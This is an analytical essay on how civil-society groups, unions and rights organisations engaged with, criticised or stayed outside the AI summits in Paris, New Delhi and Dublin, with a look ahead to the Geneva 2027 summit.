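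Nearly 100 experts attended and heard about the results of the consultation, the harm that AI does to citizens, ways to hold large developers to account, and African civil society's part in AI governance. They then worked on a "wish list" for future summits. The organisers also asked them to discuss whether civil society had been "successfully and meaningfully involved" in the preparations for Paris.

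The immediate results were mostly procedural. Renaissance Numérique (2025) reported that more than 80 experts had signed its call for three measures to include civil society better, and that the list would go to the organisers of the next summit. About 30 people from civil society met for brunch the day after the summit to discuss working together. These results are useful to a movement, but a group could have got most of them from a parallel event. Accreditation did not bring much of an audience either, because some 70 side events took place that day.

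#### The counter-summit

Unions and artists gathered for a counter-summit called "For a humanism of our time" on the afternoon of 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde, less than a kilometre from the Grand Palais. Éric Sadin, a philosopher who writes about digital technology, devised the event, and the National Union of Journalists (SNJ) co-organised it. Nouvel Hay (2025) announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing actors and animated-film makers, and said that Anne Hidalgo, the mayor of Paris, would attend. Nineteen artists' and authors' organisations backed the event in a statement by the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025) that opposed the "pillage" of creative works and the growing insecurity of workers.

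The speakers talked mainly about how AI was already affecting their jobs. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) quotes Sandrine Larizza, a union representative at the French employment service, who said that automation there made staff work faster while meeting fewer of the public's needs. Marie Vairon, from a postal workers' union, said that about 40 AI projects were being tested with postal staff and that a chatbot at the postal bank handled some 300,000 calls a month. But Stéphanie de Vanssay of the teachers' union UNSA said that pupils were using AI "whether we like it or not", and that it was urgent to explain to them how and why to use it.

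The unions gave this detailed evidence on the future of work, one of the summit's own themes, in a different building. The artists' statement said the counter-summit would "finally" let such people speak, which suggests they felt excluded from the official programme but does not show that any of them had turned down a place there. The testimony at the counter-summit did get publicity, and VOA's report contrasted it directly with President Macron's call for more investment in AI.

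Some critics of the summit wanted to get in. SNJ-CGT (2025), a journalists' union separate from the SNJ, called the event "capitalisme-show" but protested that the organisers had refused to admit recognised specialist reporters. It demanded press access to the summit and a transparent admission procedure.

#### Hiatus

The Hiatus coalition disagreed with the summit more fundamentally. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, started the coalition with other French organisations in the run-up to the summit. The coalition's manifesto, *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (La Quadrature du Net, 2025), criticises the assumption that AI will bring progress as long as somebody manages the risks. The coalition argues that AI on its present scale depends on a huge concentration of data, capital and natural resources in a few companies, and that it worsens working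 conditions, discrimination and environmental damage. The manifesto accepts that particular applications might serve the general interest, but demands democratic control of the technology and "a drastic limitation of its uses".

Better access would not have met these demands, because Hiatus objected to the widespread deployment of AI that the summit existed to encourage. It even dismissed the EU's AI Act, which many rights groups had fought to strengthen, as a law mainly meant to promote a market. The coalition planned further joint actions over the following months to turn the manifesto into policy, so the summit was more an occasion for its launch than its main target. A smaller student group, AGAIP (2025), had a similar outlook and blocked a university building on 7 February to stop classes that it thought celebrated technological development.

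### What the critics said and what engagement could point to

Before the Paris summit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American digital-rights group, criticised the main programme for having no panel on discrimination or sustainability, although human rights came up in a few sessions. It also found that industry speakers notably outnumbered those from civil society, and concluded that a summit "captured by industry interests" could not transform global policy. Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025) urged governments not to let corporate interests sway them.

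The directors of AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, went to Paris and had a more mixed verdict. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) thought that AI's environmental impact had become a lasting subject of international politics. They also welcomed Current AI, a new initiative for AI in the public interest, and were encouraged that it was receiving some of the money on offer. But they thought most of the announcements rested on the idea that Europe needed more and bigger AI with lighter regulation.

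Current AI is the best result that supporters of engagement can claim from Paris, because it gave the public-interest theme an institution and a budget. Civil society's influence on it is unclear. The organisers chose the themes, and Renaissance Numérique does not list a foundation of this kind among the main demands from the consultation. The organisers also favoured projects that showed AI doing good, and the Paris Peace Forum (2025), which coordinated the participation of outside groups, brought 50 such projects to the Grand Palais. Funding public-interest AI suits a host who wants to promote the technology, and it does not require companies to change anything.

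The money was also small beside the summit's other announcements. *AI Summit* (2025), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, cites 109 billion euros of private investment in France and an EU plan to mobilise 200 billion. It also found that the summit's declaration referred to human rights and humanitarian law, but in "weak and generic" language. Campaigners can later quote such a passage to governments, though it creates no new rights. La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit* (2025) was harsher and said that the talk of "humanist" AI had fooled no one.

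### Did the agenda decide who went?

PauseAI had welcomed the Bletchley agenda that rights groups objected to, although it wanted stronger action. The Paris themes included work, culture and the public interest, and this time PauseAI asked for a different summit.

But the rights groups did not take the safety camp's place. ARTICLE 19 had signed the open letter against Bletchley and noted how few civil-society representatives were inside (ARTICLE 19, 2023). After Paris, it looked back on the Bletchley Declaration with some approval, because that text had at least warned of "significant risks" and the urgency of addressing them. The French had moved the agenda away from extreme risks, but not very far towards rights. Much of the room this left on the agenda went to investment and competitiveness, which neither camp had asked for.

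The agenda did not generally decide whether groups attended. AlgorithmWatch went even though the agenda gave it good reason to stay away, and PauseAI remained interested in the series after France renamed it. Hiatus is the clearest exception, since its objection to the summit's whole purpose would have made attendance hard to justify. The agenda had more influence than invitations on what groups complained about, but less on where they complained. Invitations could also depend on a powerful ally. Before Bletchley, Kamala Harris's office helped ensure that civil-society leaders were invited, according to a source quoted by ITPro Today.

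This also makes a joint boycott over the agenda hard to organise. In 2023 the safety campaigners would have had no reason to join one, and by 2025 some rights groups had places on a programme closer to their interests. A complaint about access would unite more groups, because the Korean organisations, the British unions and ARTICLE 19 had all raised it, with ARTICLE 19 criticising "opaque invitation processes".

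None of the groups described here publicly refused an invitation to Seoul or Paris or announced a walk-out. EFF, ARTICLE 19 and La Quadrature du Net severely criticised the Paris summit but did not call for a boycott. An organisation may have declined quietly, but a quiet refusal loses most of a boycott's value as a protest.

AlgorithmWatch came closest to a refusal, though it attended the summit. The French government used the event to launch a Coalition for Sustainable AI, which AlgorithmWatch would not join because the founding document contained no enforceable obligations. "AlgorithmWatch does generally not participate in window-dressing activities", Müller and Spielkamp wrote. The group joined more than 100 civil-society organisations in a separate coalition on the same subject. It could still talk to people at the summit while keeping its name off a text it thought worthless. Any attending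 group can do the same, which answers at least part of the worry that attending lends a summit legitimacy.

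## New Delhi and Dublin 2026: whether to attend at all

In January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked groups that try to hold technology companies to account, "Should we even engage?" The institute knew the value of attending from experience, since its executive director had spoken at the Bletchley summit.

### AI Now's question

AI Now was doubtful partly because of the pledges. It argued that when a summit celebrates voluntary commitments, the public gets "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. The pledges also focus on future risks from the most advanced systems and mostly leave out present problems such as job losses and children's safety online.

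AI Now also criticised the access on offer, calling the channels for participation "often box-checking". It complained that organisers consistently set aside the second day for closed conversations between governments and companies, with hardly anyone from civil society present. AI Now had itself been one of the exceptions at Bletchley, where Amba Kak spoke on the second day.

The hardest objection to answer is that attending takes time from other work. AI Now thought campaigns against the industry were strongest at the national level and, for data centres, in particular towns. It asked whether the summits distracted from that work. Better access would not remove this objection, because a group with three staff loses the same week of local campaigning however well the host treats it.

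AI Now still saw a reason to engage, because a summit gives campaigners a chance to contest how people describe AI. The British hosts' focus on existential risk at Bletchley provoked a heated debate about existing harms. The French chose public-interest AI as a theme, which let campaigners argue that such projects would fail unless governments also tackled the dominance of the technology giants. But AI Now admitted that the lasting news from Paris was President Macron's promotion of France's AI champions, which suggests that the debate there had little effect on how the press described the summit.

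AI Now expected a contest at the New Delhi summit over India's claims to lead the Global South and to offer a "third way" between the United States and China. It wanted to know whether "democratisation" would mean sharing control of computing power and data, or only giving everyone access to a chatbot. As a warning, it pointed to India's digital payments system, which the government built on an open protocol, partly as an alternative to Big Tech, and which Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate. If governments sign a declaration in favour of openness without defining it, companies can claim to have delivered it.

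AI Now then joined the Aapti Institute and The Maybe in announcing a series of conversations on the summit's themes with critics such as Naomi Klein and Timnit Gebru. The series did not require a summit pass, so AI Now's argument supports engaging with a summit's themes more than it supports attending.

### Who ran the New Delhi programme

Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the 793 public events on the programme the day before the summit opened (Gupta, 2026, *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*). Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations organised another 35 per cent.

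If those categories do not overlap much, about a quarter of the programme, or some 200 events, was left for everyone else. That is a lot by the standards of Bletchley or Seoul. The count also does not show who spoke, since a ministry can invite a critic onto its panel.

The programme had a "CEO Roundtable" and a "Leaders' Plenary", but Gupta found no civil-society plenary with comparable prestige or access to heads of state. A rough keyword search also found words like "innovation" and "scale" throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries.

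Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report that New Delhi was the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only, and cite 600,000 recorded participants. But they also report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, complained that the organisers had kept civil society out of the main discussions on one day. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room for the last session of the last day. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

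At the summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played down AI's energy use by remarking that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human. Alanoca and Okolo argue that comparisons like this go unchallenged when civil society is not actively engaged. This is a good reason to want a critic on the same stage as Altman, but a weaker reason to accept a panel in a distant room, because a critic there has to answer him through the press, as a critic at home would.

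Amnesty International was harsher about the summits than Jeni Tennison, who was also disappointed by New Delhi but gave Bletchley some credit. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Erika Guevara Rosas, who directs Amnesty's research and campaigns, said that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start". She called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for rights. But Amnesty addressed its demands to governments and did not tell other groups to stay away.

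### What an accredited event could buy

The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics, and human-rights and press-freedom groups, had the most ambitious civil-society programme in New Delhi for which figures are available. It and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi supported travel for four dozen academics and civil-society experts from the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside the rich North, according to the Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*. Close to 300 people came to a forum for academics and civil society on 16 February. The official side event the next day also drew people from governments and companies. The partners had prepared with meetings in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town and elsewhere.

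Amnesty's phrase "woefully absent" is too strong if taken literally. Hundreds of people from civil society and universities were in New Delhi with the host's approval, and some could not have afforded to come otherwise. Gupta mentions hotel rooms at $6,000 a night.

But the people who ran the programme came close to Amnesty's view on influence. Hickok and colleagues, who work for the two partner organisations, credited India with setting up working groups and accrediting events before and during the summit. They also wrote that the terms of civil society's participation "weren't negotiated; they were granted". In their view, the New Delhi Declaration failed to address human rights and created no way to check whether voluntary commitments were kept. They concluded that meaningful participation takes more than paying for travel and organising events. This conclusion deserves more weight than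 the same remark from someone who didn't attend, because they had just done both on a large scale.

The programme also had several tiers of sponsors, so few groups could copy it. A group without such backing is more likely to get one of the roughly 200 remaining slots and pay for its own hotel.

Alanoca and Okolo noticed that as the official agendas have narrowed, surrounding events such as AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium have become more established venues for people who work on AI ethics and safety. These events may well be better than the summit's own panels, but they also let a host send its critics there instead of including them in the official program.

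### Dublin: 45 speaking slots and one trade unionist

Ireland held the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026 to showcase its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. Although the event was not part of the summit series, it is the closest test of whether to attend or stay outside, because the host changed the programme under pressure and the unions involved left a record of what they had asked for.

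The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026) gives the theme as "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness" and says delegates could attend only by invitation. A separate government notice, *International AI Summit 2026*, listed leaders, chief executives, investors, innovators and academics as attendees but did not mention unions or civil society.

Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, reported that companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots (82 per cent) at the Dublin summit. Three European commissioners, the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister) and three other Irish ministers had seven, and a trade unionist had one. No civil-society organisation or academic had a slot. A panel on AI in health consisted of three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides,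 with no one representing patients or health authorities.

A place in the audience could still have been useful. Ireland was chairing the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, which would amend parts of the EU's digital rules, including its data-protection law. About 1,500 people were due to attend, among them officials working on European policy and executives from the companies that the rules cover. A group worried about the Omnibus might have gained more from talking informally with them than from giving a speech.

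#### How the union got its slot

The earliest request on record came from a public body, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC). In its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), dated 17 April, the commission asked the organisers to include rights experts as speakers and offered to suggest names. The commission is also one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act, so the department had good reason to answer. Two months later, the commission's director wrote in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (Malone, 2026) that it had received no response and that the programme so far showed no consideration of fundamental rights. The final agenda had no speaker from the commission or from any rights group, although the speakers on the official website included Michael McGrath,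 the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection.

Michael Birtwistle says that comments made months before the Bletchley summit widened its agenda. The commission wrote politely six months before the Dublin event and offered to help, but achieved little.

On 16 July the Financial Services Union (2026), which represents bank staff, said publicly that it was "really disappointing" that a panel on AI in the workplace would have no one speaking for employees. It asked the minister to invite unions to "attend and participate fully". The union says it later lobbied the government and met Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI.

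DATA-CWU, the tech workers' branch of the Communications Workers' Union (CWU), announced a counter-summit. Ian McArdle, the union's deputy general secretary, explained in Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers’ AI Counter-Summit* that members thought "token representation would be insufficient". On 4 September, CWU's *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), a notice to members, said the official summit still had no worker representatives.

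Within the next five weeks, the organisers gave a CWU representative half of a ten-minute slot called "The Changing World of Work" and gave the other half to the employers' group Technology Ireland. Carolan (2026) reported in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* that they added the representative after members of parliament had challenged the minister in charge about the lack of worker representation at a committee hearing.

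The timing suggests that the hearing mattered most, since the July complaint had produced no speaker by early September. But the politicians took up a grievance that the unions had already made public, and the lobbying and the planned counter-summit may also have helped. Outsiders cannot separate these causes. Unlike most groups at a summit abroad, the Irish unions had a parliament that could question the host.

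If the two speakers divided the slot equally, the CWU had about five minutes in a one-day programme. McArdle's remark about token representation fits such a small slot rather well. The union was probably still sensible to accept it, because speaking for five minutes required little of the union and did not stop anyone from criticising the event.

#### The counter-summit and the protest

The Workers' AI Counter Summit took place at the CWU's head office on 10 and 11 October, the weekend before the official event. According to DATA-CWU's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), the speakers included Abeba Birhane, an AI accountability researcher at Trinity College Dublin, and Paris Marx, a technology writer. Sonia Fereidooni of the British union United Tech and Allied Workers was to discuss the campaign to unionise staff at Google DeepMind. Another panel covered fundamental rights in AI governance. The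 participating organisations included ARTICLE 19, Oxfam and the corporate research group SOMO.

Like the Paris counter-summit, it focused on work. The branch asked who decides how AI enters a workplace, what collective bargaining should cover and what kinds of technology workers want. The organisers described the event as a challenge to AI developed "simply for profit" and "not a blanket rejection of technology". It also got coverage abroad, from the American public radio network NPR (Rubin, 2026, *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI*).

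The CWU therefore had a counter-summit and a place on the official stage within five days. The government in Dublin gave the union a slot even though a CWU branch was organising the opposition. Supporters of attendance sometimes worry that a group will lose its invitation if it openly opposes a summit, as Friends of the Earth seems to have lost its access in Copenhagen because of protests. But a large union with allies in parliament is hard to leave out, and a small digital-rights group might not get the same treatment.

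The Centre for Digital Ethics organised a third event, as a parallel event rather than a counter-summit. It called the event a "complementary public-interest conversation" about the values that technology should serve.

Protesters gathered outside the summit with placards against AI's environmental and social effects and its military uses. Casey (2026), in *Protest to take place at International AI Summit in Dublin next week*, had named the left-wing party People Before Profit, Your Tech = Their Deaths and Pals for Palestine Ireland among the groups planning to protest. Delegates also passed a picket of public-sector workers who were taking part in a separate national strike.

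#### Did anyone refuse to go?

The facts Carolan reports look more like exclusion than a boycott, although her headline phrase "Civil Society Sits Out" could suggest the latter. The summit was invitation-only, and no civil-society group was on the agenda. The guest list was not public, so somebody may have quietly declined, but no group seems to have announced a refusal. The groups at the counter-summit could oppose the official event without having been invited to it.

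The Financial Services Union did not make its attendance conditional, although the title of its October statement might suggest otherwise. The union's *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026), issued the day before the summit, confirmed that it would go as a delegate. The union did not threaten, in this statement or in its July one, to stay away if the government did not give unions a speaker. It asked for a place, lobbied until it had one and then accepted it, while complaining that unions "should not have to lobby" for such invitations. This is inside engagement after a public campaign. A real condition would have required the union to be ready to refuse, which is hard for a group whose main complaint is that it was not invited.

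#### What else the unions could point to

On the day of the summit the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, announced a new forum on AI's effects in the workplace, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He also urged critics to focus on the positives. A standing forum could be much more useful to the unions than a few minutes on stage, provided they have seats on it and it influences policy. The announcement fits what the unions had been asking for, but that does not show that they caused it.

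The Dublin summit offered civil-society groups little to negotiate. The government used it to launch the "Dublin Declaration", which it called a shared vision for "trusted, safe and sovereign AI across Europe". Several attendees told Carolan that they saw the event as mostly a national branding exercise, and the exhibition of robots and smart glasses tends to support that view.

The Financial Services Union had made more progress elsewhere. It had already negotiated an agreement with Bank of Ireland on how AI affects the workplace, and it was due before a parliamentary committee on AI the following week. The CWU's leaders wanted to end what they call the employer veto on collective bargaining, which is a question for Irish law. AI Now's doubt about summits was therefore a practical concern for both unions, because banks, tech companies and the Irish parliament were making the decisions they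 cared about most.

### The UN Dialogue and Geneva

Groups that still want an international forum now have more than one. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes every member state, which addresses the Korean groups' complaint that the AI summits are an elite club. Before the Dialogue first met, Hickok and colleagues asked for both it and the 2027 Geneva summit to be open and focused on rights. They said the AI summits could borrow procedures from older UN processes such as the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society have worked together for years.

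Their main proposal for future summits is "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society would deliberate together. This would address the problem in New Delhi better than extra panels, because groups that speak only to each other can hold any number of sessions without a minister hearing them. But it would require the host to give up some control over who meets the most senior guests, the concession the Indian organisers were least willing to make.

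Alanoca and Okolo had more practical requests for Geneva. They asked the summit to let civil society help design the agenda, to support people who would struggle with visas and with prices in one of the world's most expensive cities, and to choose dates that suit participants from different regions. The summit is now set for June, which at least avoids the Lunar New Year and Ramadan.

Neither article assumes that Geneva will be more open. Hickok and colleagues feared that fewer people from the Global Majority would attend once the summit returned to Europe, unless someone made a dedicated effort to bring them. Alanoca and Okolo noted that Geneva already hosts the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Almost half of that summit's speakers in 2025 came from technology companies, and Alanoca and Okolo say the organisers censored Abeba Birhane, who later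 spoke at the Dublin counter-summit, on critical topics.

Goodwill with the Swiss organisers may not be useful for long either. The United Arab Emirates has said it will co-host the 2027 summit and host the 2028 one, though in March 2026 Hickok and colleagues still described this as unconfirmed.

Groups may already be too late to influence much of the Geneva agenda, since the Swiss government had settled the summit's strategic direction by August 2026. They probably have a better chance of influencing who gets in and who pays for their travel.
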